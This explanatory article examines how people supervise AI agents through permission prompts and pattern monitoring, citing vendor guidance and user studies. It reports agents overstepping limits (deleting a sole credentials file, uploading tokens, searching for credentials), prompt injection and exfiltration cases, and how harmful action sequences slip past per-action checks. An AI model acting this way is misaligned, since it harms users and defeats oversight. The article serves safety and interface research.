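# Human monitoring of autonomous AI agents: checking each command or watching for patterns

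## Agents, actions and the points at which a person can check them

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions with tools. It is built around a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Besides writing replies as a chatbot does, an agent can run commands on a computer, edit files, fill in web forms and send messages, and it continues until it judges that the task is finished. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code for programmers and Claude Cowork for office work, and OpenAI's Codex. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a user can "describe an outcome, step away, and come back to finished work".

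Under the terms in Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, users are responsible for every message the agent sends and every purchase it makes, even when they step away. They therefore have a reason to check the agent, and there are two broad ways to do it. In per-action review, a person or a program judges each action before it runs. In pattern monitoring, the person or program follows the whole run and looks for signs across many actions that the agent has strayed from its task. Anthropic points Cowork users towards pattern monitoring. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether people can do either.

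### One task, ten actions

Suppose a user keeps supplier invoices in one folder and gives an agent this request: sort them into a subfolder for each supplier, then email Dana, our accountant, what we owe each one, totals only. The agent does not begin with a fixed list of steps. It takes one action (one use of a tool), reads the result, and picks the next action in the light of it. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company describes a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying, which can chain dozens of actions together. A plausible run for the invoices is short by that standard:

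| | What the agent issues | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls -la` | List everything in the folder |
| 2 | `for f in *.pdf; do pdftotext "$f"; done` | Save a plain-text copy of each PDF |
| 3 | file-reading tool | Look at one scanned invoice that yielded no text |
| 4 | `grep -i "total due" *.txt` | Find the lines that give a total |
| 5 | `mkdir Acme Birch Corvo` | Make three supplier folders |
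| 6 | `mv acme-*.pdf Acme/` (and so on) | Move each supplier's invoices into its folder |
| 7 | file-writing tool | Write a small program, `totals.py` |
| 8 | `python3 totals.py > summary.csv` | Run that program and save what it produces |
| 9 | `rm *.txt` | Delete every text file in the folder |
| 10 | email tool: to Dana, attach `summary.csv` | Send the summary |

Most of these are commands, meaning actions that run code on the computer, and someone who does not use a command line would not understand several of them. Action 9 is eight characters long, and its asterisk stands for any file name, so the agent deletes the text copies it made in action 2 and also `notes.txt`, if the user kept one there. Nobody can judge action 8 by reading it, because its effect depends on the program that the agent wrote one step earlier.

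A run leaves a trace, a record the user can look at, which includes the steps, commands, screenshots and the agent's stated reasoning. Cowork displays progress indicators and some of the reasoning as it works. Claude Code also writes every message, tool use and result to a log file on the user's machine. When the agent stops, it produces a self-report, its own summary of the work. Here the agent might write only that it sorted 46 invoices and emailed Dana the totals, which would be true but would leave out `notes.txt`.

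### Four points at which a person can check

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. They sorted the oversight work the developers described into four kinds, according to when it happens. They offer the scheme as a way to organise the work rather than an exact description of it, but it also applies well to the invoices.

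Before the run, the user can set limits, for example by connecting only the invoice folder, writing standing instructions, or keeping a list of things the agent must never delete, as one of the developers did.

The next point is approval, where the developers mostly talked about drafting a plan with the agent. Claude Code has a mode for this in which, in ordinary sessions, the agent explores and writes a plan but cannot edit the user's source files until the user accepts it. A permission prompt is a dialog that does the same job for a single action, pausing the agent until the user allows or denies it. A plan can be much less detailed than a permission prompt. A plan for the invoices might say "clean up temporary files", and a user could reasonably agree to that without seeing the asterisk.

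During the run, the user can watch the trace and interrupt. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the action in progress, while a typed correction waits until the current actions finish. Moving a few files takes a fraction of a second, so the action on the screen will often finish before the user can react, leaving only the next one to stop.

Afterwards, the user can review the result by opening the folders, reading the sent email and comparing both with the self-report. How much this review helps depends on what can still be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems such as databases. An email that Dana has already opened can't be taken back either.

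### Permission modes

Whether the user sees any prompts at all depends on the permission mode, the setting that determines which actions run without a question. The details are in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Names vary between products, but there are three basic arrangements:

| Who judges a pending action | Cowork | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
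| The user | Manual | Manual | requests go to the user |
| An automated reviewer, i.e. another check by a model | Auto | auto | auto-review |
| Nobody, with a few exceptions | Skip | bypassPermissions | full access |

The second and third rows are both forms of auto-approve, since in both the agent acts without asking the user.

Under Anthropic's rules for Claude Code, even Manual mode would run actions 1, 3 and 4 without a prompt because they only read. The other seven would each prompt the user. An intermediate mode, acceptEdits, automatically approves file edits and common file commands inside the working folder, which would cut the seven prompts to three. The deletion would run without a prompt because `rm` is one of the approved commands. Cowork, by contrast, asks by default before it permanently deletes a file.

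Codex instead uses a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, to limit what the agent can touch, and a separate approval policy to determine when it must ask. In OpenAI's Auto preset (which is different from Anthropic's auto mode), the agent works freely inside its folder and asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. It would take nine of the ten invoice actions without asking.

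Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless someone has set them otherwise. Anthropic is also making Auto the default for Cowork on most paid plans, with Enterprise as the main exception. Many users therefore now have to opt into approving each action, which used to be the normal starting point and still appears that way in older descriptions of Claude Code. Anthropic says it built auto mode because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention to permission prompts as they repeat.

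For a scheduled task, the user writes the instructions once and picks an approval mode and a frequency. The agent then runs on the vendor's servers, even with the user's computer off. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* describes each run as a separate session whose results the user can open later. Claude Code has a similar feature, called routines, but it offers no approval prompts during a run, so the user can only set limits beforehand and review the run afterwards.

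Sub-agents also make the record less detailed. An agent with a large job can start other agents and give each a part of it, such as the work for one supplier. In Claude Code, a sub-agent's individual actions stay out of the main agent's working memory and only a summary comes back, so the main agent's self-report is partly a summary of summaries.

### Why an agent does something harmful

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

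The simplest problem is an honest mistake about what an action will affect. For example, an agent might run `rm *.txt` to clean up its own leftover files, wrongly believing that the folder contains no other text files.

Another cause is over-eagerness, where the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but does something the user would not have approved. The log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another that met a login error and started searching configuration files for other credentials. An action that goes beyond what the user asked for is overreach, whatever the cause. Over-eagerness is not always easy to distinguish from honest error. Anthropic classifies an agent as over-eager for misreading an instruction and deleting shared copies of code, which could as easily be a mistake. The distinction hardly matters to a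 user reviewing the deletion before it happens.

Researchers have measured over-eagerness. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent products on 500 harmless requests, each with a temptation to do more than was asked, in about 7,500 runs with the permission checks off. One request was to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk, but another, `.env.old`, held the only copy of the credentials for a live system, and three of the four products deleted it. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on product and model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. A related benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found a rate of 19.51% across combinations of agent and model. Researchers designed these tasks to provoke the behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in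 ordinary use.

Qu and colleagues tested the effect of setting limits beforehand. Claude Code never overstepped in the paired scenarios when the request included a paragraph spelling out what it had permission to touch. When they removed only that paragraph, it overstepped in 17.1% of the scenarios.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic gives the example of an agent summarising an inbox that contains an email with an order to transfer $1000. The attack requires, Anthropic notes, that the agent both reads material from outside the user's control and is able to do something damaging. The invoice task meets both conditions. A supplier, or someone posing as one, could hide an instruction in white text on a white page. A person opening the PDF would see nothing odd,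 but action 2 would extract the instruction along with the rest of the text.

Finally, an agent might pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it tests each model for this but did not see it in practice. It has released stronger models since. As with prompt injection, the difficulty for a supervisor is that an attacker or an agent with its own goal could choose steps because each will pass a check, whereas a mistaken agent does not try to look innocent.

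### Harm in one action and harm in a sequence

Some harms are visible in a single action. If action 10 were addressed to a stranger instead of Dana, the permission prompt would show the wrong address. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this a local violation, because the proposed action and its details are enough to recognise it. The deletion in action 9 is nearly local. The full command is visible, but the reader also has to know that `notes.txt` exists.

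What they call a cumulative violation can be recognised only by relating the action to earlier ones. Their example is close to the invoice task. A user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but a planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

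In the ten-action example, the equivalent change is in action 7. In the good run, `totals.py` writes one line for each of the three suppliers, while in the bad run it writes every line of every invoice, including bank details. Both versions save the result as `summary.csv`, and action 10 is identical in both runs. Action 7 doesn't look harmful on its own either, even to a user who can read the program, because copying rows into a file on one's own computer hurts nobody. The harm comes from actions 7 and 10 combined with two words in the original request.

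An agent can expose private information even without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) describes how an agent can combine several tool results to infer private facts that no single result contains, so checking access to each tool separately does not help much. Different agents can also carry out the steps. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes one agent reading from a sensitive source and a later one writing related values into a message or a form.

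Some violations are harder still to catch because even the complete run looks fine. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose it offers different meeting times depending on whether a busy slot is an ordinary meeting or a confidential job interview. Every proposal it sends is accurate and within its permission. A person can detect the leak only by comparing two runs that are alike except for the hidden reason, and a user normally has only one.

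In the invoice folder example, a wrong address would be visible on the screen at action 10. The asterisk is visible at action 9, but a user would have to know what it does and remember the notes to see why it matters. The bank details are in a file that nobody has opened, so a user would not have seen them.

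## What vendors tell users to watch for, and what this assumes

Anthropic's advice on supervising Cowork is a short paragraph on its safety page, the second of ten tips, headed "Monitor tasks, not just commands". Anthropic tells users that Cowork displays what it is doing, but that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". Instead, they should watch for unexpected patterns, and Anthropic gives two examples, Claude accessing files or websites the user didn't mention and the task expanding beyond the request. If something "feels off", the user should stop the task immediately.

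The phrase "Not just commands" in the heading suggests that users should check both the commands and the task, but the paragraph tells them to watch the task instead. The paragraph's advice is more realistic, since even the small invoice job took ten actions.

Elsewhere on the page, in a general list of precautions, Anthropic asks users to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", but doesn't describe any. In the last of the ten tips, it tells users to stop the task and report it if Claude suddenly starts discussing unrelated topics, tries to reach unexpected resources, or asks for sensitive information unprompted. Those are mostly signs of an attack, while the two questions also cover overreach by an agent that nobody has attacked.

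### Limits that Anthropic acknowledges

Scheduled tasks are the clearest exception. Anthropic says users cannot monitor them in real time and recommends starting with low-risk jobs such as summaries. It advises against scheduling anything that involves sensitive files, sends messages or makes purchases, and asks users to review the output after each run.

Anthropic warns that in both Auto and Skip modes, even when the user is present, an agent that reads injected instructions "could act on those instructions before you notice". It recommends switching to Manual if the task involves sensitive files, accounts or sites, if the user is new to a tool, or if a mistake would be hard to undo. So its general advice is to watch for patterns, but it recommends per-action review when a mistake would be serious. The two are compatible, since someone who doesn't intend to read every command may still want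 to see an email before it goes out.

In Cowork, a user can set a single connector tool (one that links Claude to another service, such as an email account) to "Always ask", and Claude should then ask before each use in every mode. In its introduction to Cowork, Anthropic notes that the user's answer replaces the automated check for that tool. If the user clicks "Allow" without reading, neither the user nor the automated check has reviewed the action. Anthropic also warns that Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking.

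Anthropic explicitly extends users' responsibility for Claude's actions to scheduled tasks, the same tasks that it says they cannot watch.

### Six assumptions

For the advice to protect someone, several things have to be true. Anthropic does not list them, but they follow from what it asks the user to do:

1. The user is watching.
2. What the user sees is complete and legible.
3. The user knows what a normal run looks like.
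4. Trouble shows as a pattern before the harm is done.
5. Stopping the task works in time.
6. The user is the right party to carry this duty.

None of these assumptions has to hold perfectly. A user who glances at the screen every few minutes could still catch an agent that spends an hour on the wrong task. But the advice gets weaker with each assumption that fails, and if any of the first five fails, that alone can let a particular harm through.

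Anthropic's description of the product makes it doubtful that users are watching (assumption 1). Anthropic invites them to step away and advertises that Claude keeps working after they close the laptop. Users can open the same session on a phone to see its progress and redirect it, but this is closer to checking in than to watching, and a short task like the invoices would probably finish before the first check.

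Whether the display is legible (assumption 2) depends on who is reading it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, gives the example `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` from a folder and its subfolders. Anthropic writes that a non-technical worker shouldn't have to judge a command like this. That supports the advice not to validate each command, but someone watching for patterns has to work from the same trace and may have to find the names of the affected files in commands they can't read.

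The display may also give users the wrong idea of what the agent can reach. Anthropic's computer use feature lets Claude click and type on the user's own screen, and Claude isn't restricted to the folders the user has connected. Anthropic says it can open, change or delete files elsewhere through the apps the user approves. If Claude clicks a link in one of those apps, the link opens even if it leads to an app the user never approved.

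Both of Anthropic's questions compare the run with the request, so they only help a user who knows what the request would normally involve (assumption 3). People tend to give few details when they delegate a task. One of Anthropic's example requests, to organise the Downloads folder by type and date, could involve hundreds of files and names none of them. Ordinary runs also include steps nobody asked for. Claude can update a folder's standing instructions on its own during a session, and with the Excel and PowerPoint add-ins it may move a chart from one to the other without an explicit instruction. In the invoice task, the user never mentioned `totals.py`, and there is nothing wrong with it in the good run.

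The comparison can also fail in the other direction, if the harmful step is already in the request. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. Most of it looked like routine setup, but one step asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. An employee who checked whether Claude was opening files the request didn't mention would have found none. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's file and network access would have prevented this.

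The word "creeping" suggests that trouble builds up gradually (assumption 4), which is only sometimes true. An attentive user gets some warning when an agent meets a login error and starts looking through configuration files for other credentials. But deleting `notes.txt` takes a single command, and the email with the bank details uses only the folder and the recipient that the user named. Similarly, Anthropic says that once an attack arriving through a tool's results has made the agent leak data, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call" (an ordinary, permitted request from one program to another). Anthropic therefore tries to inspect tool results before the model reads them.

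Even a visible warning is only useful if the user has time to act on it (assumption 5). In the invoice example, there might be a second or two between the deletion and the email. Anthropic also recommends using a dedicated working folder and backing up important files, which is more useful here because it doesn't depend on how quickly anyone reacts. With those in place, a user who noticed the missing notes the next day could still get them back.

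There are decent arguments on both sides about whether the user should have the duty to monitor (assumption 6). The user wrote the request and chose what to connect, and nobody else can say for certain that Dana should get only the totals. But Anthropic decides what the trace shows and which mode is the default, and it can study attacks on many users, whereas each user sees only their own runs. Users could also be held responsible for the outcome even if they are not best placed to prevent a bad one.

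Anthropic's documents are in some tension on what users need to watch for. In a comparison of its products, Anthropic lists "user reliance" for Claude Code as "must interpret bash" (the language of the commands), and for Cowork as not applicable. The comparison was about ways to isolate the agent, and the version of Cowork it described ran in a sealed virtual machine on the user's own computer. On the safety page, Anthropic says that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude reads or does through the access the user has granted. The invoice email involved that kind of access, so isolation would not have stopped it.

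In a company, other people can do some of the monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, owners can send a live record of tool use, file access and approval decisions to their security team's monitoring software. By default, members must also approve, for each task, any connector tool that can change data. Anthropic still asks individual users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions.

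### The objection from Willison and PromptArmor

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, published the same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected that it was not fair to ask "regular non-programmer users" to watch for suspicious actions, as Anthropic's guidance did. As far as he could tell, Cowork was Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a sandbox already set up. It was therefore meant to attract the people least likely to understand what it was doing.

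Willison's own first task gives some idea of what non-programmers would see. He asked Cowork to go through his blog drafts, check which he had already published, and suggest the ones closest to ready. It began with a long `find` command ending in `-exec ls -la {} \;`. The deletion command in Anthropic's engineering article has the same construction, but with `rm` in place of `ls -la`, which lists files. The request included a plain description, "Find draft files modified in the last 90 days". A non-programmer could easily follow that, but would be relying on the agent's account of its own command. Cowork then ran 44 searches of his site. Willison was happy with the answer and nothing went wrong, but probably few people would still be reading carefully by the later searches.

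Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on Cowork in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. PromptArmor quoted Willison's objection and agreed with it because Anthropic intended Cowork for the general public. It also complained that Anthropic was telling users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to let it organise their desktops. This complaint still has some merit, since Anthropic now suggests dropping receipts into a folder for an expense report but advises on its safety page against giving Claude access to financial documents.

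PromptArmor's attack also shows how little the first of the two questions can help. A hidden instruction made Cowork upload a file to an attacker's Anthropic account, by a route Anthropic has since closed. The file came from a folder the user had asked Cowork to analyse, so the user had effectively mentioned it, and the destination was Anthropic's own service. To see the upload, a user would have had to expand a block labelled "Running command" and understand its contents. Even so, PromptArmor said it hoped that publishing the attack would help users recognise suspicious actions, so it presumably didn't think the task was hopeless.

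I would not treat the objection as evidence about what people can do, because neither Willison nor PromptArmor reported a test with non-programmers.

Willison's objection is about who the product is for, and it addresses the vaguest of Anthropic's tips. The two questions under "Monitor tasks, not just commands" require less knowledge, since a user can wonder why Claude has opened an unfamiliar website without knowing what a prompt injection is. It also isn't obvious that programmers do much better. In the same post, Willison admitted that he habitually runs Claude Code with its permission checks off.

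By May, Anthropic had accepted a good part of the argument. In its usage data, experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually and interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic called this way of working fallible because it requires users to be "technical and attentive enough to notice drift in the first place". It expected drift to become harder to notice as models write more ambitious commands, and thought this kind of oversight would be much less likely to work once people run several agents at the same time. Most of the users it was describing are developers. Cowork users need much the same skill to follow the advice they are given, but by Anthropic's own account they are less likely to have it.

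### How the guidance has changed

The passage is unchanged from Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely*, a copy of the safety page from 10 February 2026, when Cowork was still a research preview for macOS. The tip that Willison objected to is also still there.

The material around them has changed. The February version had five tips, and the version of 24 November has ten. The additions cover scheduled tasks, matching oversight to the stakes, computer use, data moving between apps, and what a cloud session can reach on the user's computer. In February, Anthropic did not mention approval modes on the page, so a worried user would have read about watching and stopping but not about switching to Manual. The list of things users are responsible for now also includes scheduled tasks and computer use.

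Anthropic also lists six safety measures now, up from two in February. The actual change is somewhat smaller, since Willison had already found Cowork running in a virtual machine in January. Still, the newer guidance relies less on watching alone. It gives users more ways to limit the agent in advance and is clearer about when watching won't work.

Some revisions correct earlier claims. On 8 November, Anthropic still told users that Claude "always asks before permanently deleting files, in any mode". By 24 November, it said instead that Claude asks by default and that the protection does not cover computer use. It had also added that the automated reviewer in Auto mode skips most connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow". The original promise about deletion remains in the list of safety measures further up the same page, so a user who read only that list could reasonably expect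 a prompt and not get one.

### Approval and watching in other products

Anthropic gives similar advice for Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's browser. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells users who want to review every action to choose Manual, and tells everyone to stop the task if Claude turns to unrelated topics, visits unexpected websites or requests sensitive information. Anthropic reports that attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests of the current setup. On that evidence, the user's role is to catch rare failures, which is a smaller role than the list of signs might suggest but not necessarily an easier one.

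Anthropic relies much less on the user watching Claude Duet, an agent that monitors connected accounts and works while the user is away. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* that Duet asks for approval before actions like making payments, deleting information or sending potentially sensitive messages. The request shows the content and the recipients. Anthropic prohibits some actions even with approval, including trading securities and moving money between bank accounts. A separate program checks outgoing messages for sensitive information, and Anthropic instructs Duet never to share full bank account numbers. If Duet had handled the invoices, those safeguards might have caught the bank details without the user opening the file, although Anthropic acknowledges that the checks can miss things.

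Duet's design still depends on people reading the requests they do get. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic called approval fatigue "a serious issue" and said it would keep adjusting how often Duet requests approval.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on certain sites. OpenAI's explanation of prompt injection says that on sensitive sites the user must keep the tab active to watch the agent work. Anthropic only recommends watching, while OpenAI's product enforces a condition for it. But an active tab doesn't show that the user is looking at the page or would recognise a problem.

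| Product | What the user approves | What the user watches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Actions in Manual mode; permanent deletions by default, except in computer use | Any task, for unmentioned files or sites and for growing scope |
| Claude in Chrome | Every action in Manual mode; certain high-risk actions, such as downloads | Any task, for unrelated topics, unexpected sites or requests for sensitive information |
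| Claude Duet | Payments, deletions and potentially sensitive messages, among others | A task list, which the user can check during the work |
| ChatGPT agent | High-impact actions, such as purchases | The agent's work on certain sensitive sites, with general monitoring advised elsewhere |

Companies can connect OpenAI's workspace agents to their own apps. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says each action that can change data needs human approval by default, but an agent's author can configure this. A colleague who uses the agent may therefore be working with approval rules that someone else chose.

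OpenAI also offers a setting that doesn't require the user to approve or watch anything. Lockdown Mode, described in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web and other services, including live web access. OpenAI introduced it for enterprise plans in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June. ChatGPT can do less in this mode, and OpenAI recommends it for people with higher security needs or for times when the added protection seems worth the lost features.

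## Experiments in which people approve actions one at a time

Evidence that people click through permission prompts predates AI agents, and Hossain and colleagues summarize some of the main studies. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tended to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looked like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation, or understood them. Psychologists call the underlying process habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly. Approval fatigue is much the same process in people who supervise agents. More encouragingly, a large 2013 field study of browser security warnings by Akhawe and Felt found that how well a warning worked depended strongly on its design.

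### One dangerous command in a coding session

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved the command.

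The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automated reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester approved and allowed only six that a tester refused.

Those counts also give a rough idea of how much a person would add as a second check. The automated reviewer let 116 commands through, and the testers caught six of them. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. More attentive testers might have added more.

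Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but it can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised the timing of the swap. If it didn't, part of the decline could reflect which testers got that far, since someone who clicks without reading will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

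Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that auto mode would become the default a week later, and used the figures to justify the change. The announcement gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how clear the danger was. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the automated reviewer stopped in the study. That is a serious omission, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

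The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not have harmed them. Real users could lose their own files, so they might read commands more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "developers" in a chart caption, so it is also unclear how closely they resembled its customers.

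Willison (2026), who had criticised Anthropic's advice to Cowork users in January, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which rest on a different evaluation.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that a business runs on), despite the catch rate of 13.6%. The two are not necessarily inconsistent, because someone who has decided to check one change to a live database is likely to read it more closely than a tester who has to get past a prompt to finish a coding exercise.

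### Eighteen everyday actions in plain language

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, with email in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and tidying up in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

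Yan described every action in a plain sentence, for example "Read your recent bank transactions", and put the technical tool name behind an information icon. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- Per-action approval: 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Model-filtered approval: 44 people decided on the ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven cases of overreach. They saw the other eight marked as handled automatically.
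- User-written rules: 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories, namely spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

Participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach with model-filtered approval and about 40% with user-written rules.

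The approval rates for the seven actions were as follows. The rates in the last column cover only the cases in which a participant's own rule led to a prompt.

| Overreach action | Per-action | Model-filtered | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
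| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The airport call lowers the averages considerably. Without it, people with per-action approval blocked about 68% of the overreach. Many participants presumably thought confirming a flight was a good idea, even though they hadn't asked for it.

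User-written rules did surprisingly poorly, given that these participants had thought about their limits in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 133 of 199 overreach actions (67%), compared with a 40% approval rate among people who reviewed every action individually. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. "Never" rules blocked another 31, which are already counted in the 40% of overreach actions stopped overall with user-written rules, so the poor result isn't due to leaving out the most cautious choices.

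Some participants also contradicted what they had said a few minutes earlier. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked everyone how the assistant should handle eight example actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an example, set the category to "ask", and then received a prompt for the matching overreach action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Yan notes that they may have had good reasons to reconsider, and the study can't show why they did. In the private-information category, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know this when they wrote the rule, and keeping the option open probably seemed sensible.

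Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well they are protected.

The simulation took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Yan told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. Yan first assigned participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the group with user-written rules. That group had only 16 people in the original random sample, where it still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group with per-action approval. In the full sample, the gap between these two groups remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between user-written rules and model-filtered approval did not.

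### Redesigned prompts

Hossain and colleagues' trial of November 2026 is the closest of these experiments to a direct test of what a prompt should contain. They gave 80 volunteers 12 approval decisions each, half of them unsafe, and assigned 20 people to each of four kinds of prompt. The prompts differed in how much they revealed about the action and what had led to it:

| What the person saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
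|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, a prompt of the last kind would repeat the words "totals only" before the agent emails Dana. It would also show that `summary.csv`, the file the agent is about to send her, contains data from the full invoice rows. It wouldn't label this a violation, so the user would still have to compare the two statements, but without having to remember the request or work out where the file came from.

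Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the trial was too small to tell. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the log, with an uncertainty range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with or without the consequence statement.

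The better prompts also take longer to read. The invoice task would trigger seven prompts in Claude Code's Manual mode, which would take about four minutes to read at 33 seconds each. Fifty prompts would take nearly half an hour, and few people would keep spending that long on each one.

The researchers assumed that the consequence statements in the trial were correct, but a real product would have to generate them. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software recognised 69 of 80 cumulative violations. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could make people trust the prompt too much, and they propose testing whether reviewers notice such errors.

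Interrupting people has a more mixed record. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One hidden instruction, for example, changed which job candidate an agent recommended. Afterwards, 8.6% of participants who had seen a general warning at the start said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual. This rose to 20.0% among those who saw a small reminder beside each response, and 25.0% among those who got a dialog that stopped them when the output was suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so these percentages may not be exact.

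The dialog helped most where the participant could easily check the work. In a web search task, 50% of people who saw the dialog noticed a problem, compared with 9.8% of those who saw the general warning. In an email task, the shares were 15% and 9.3%. Warnings could also backfire. People who saw the reminder or the dialog and still missed the attack often said they trusted agents more afterwards, and some said the alerts made them feel safer. Something similar might have happened to the participants in Yan's study who told the assistant to ask first, although Yan didn't test this.

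Another approach, called "cognitive forcing", makes people think before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises work on it by Buçinca and colleagues. When people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong, they relied on bad suggestions less than when they only received an explanation. But participants found the stricter versions less pleasant to use, which could easily push users towards switching the prompts off if an agent asks for approval dozens of times a day.

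*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce the number of prompts instead. An ordinary "Always allow" button lets an agent use a tool permanently, for any purpose. The redesigned version offered narrower permissions, such as reading files within one project, and asked the user again when the agent went outside them. In a trial, 16 participants chose the narrow "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary button, and 15 of them preferred the new design.

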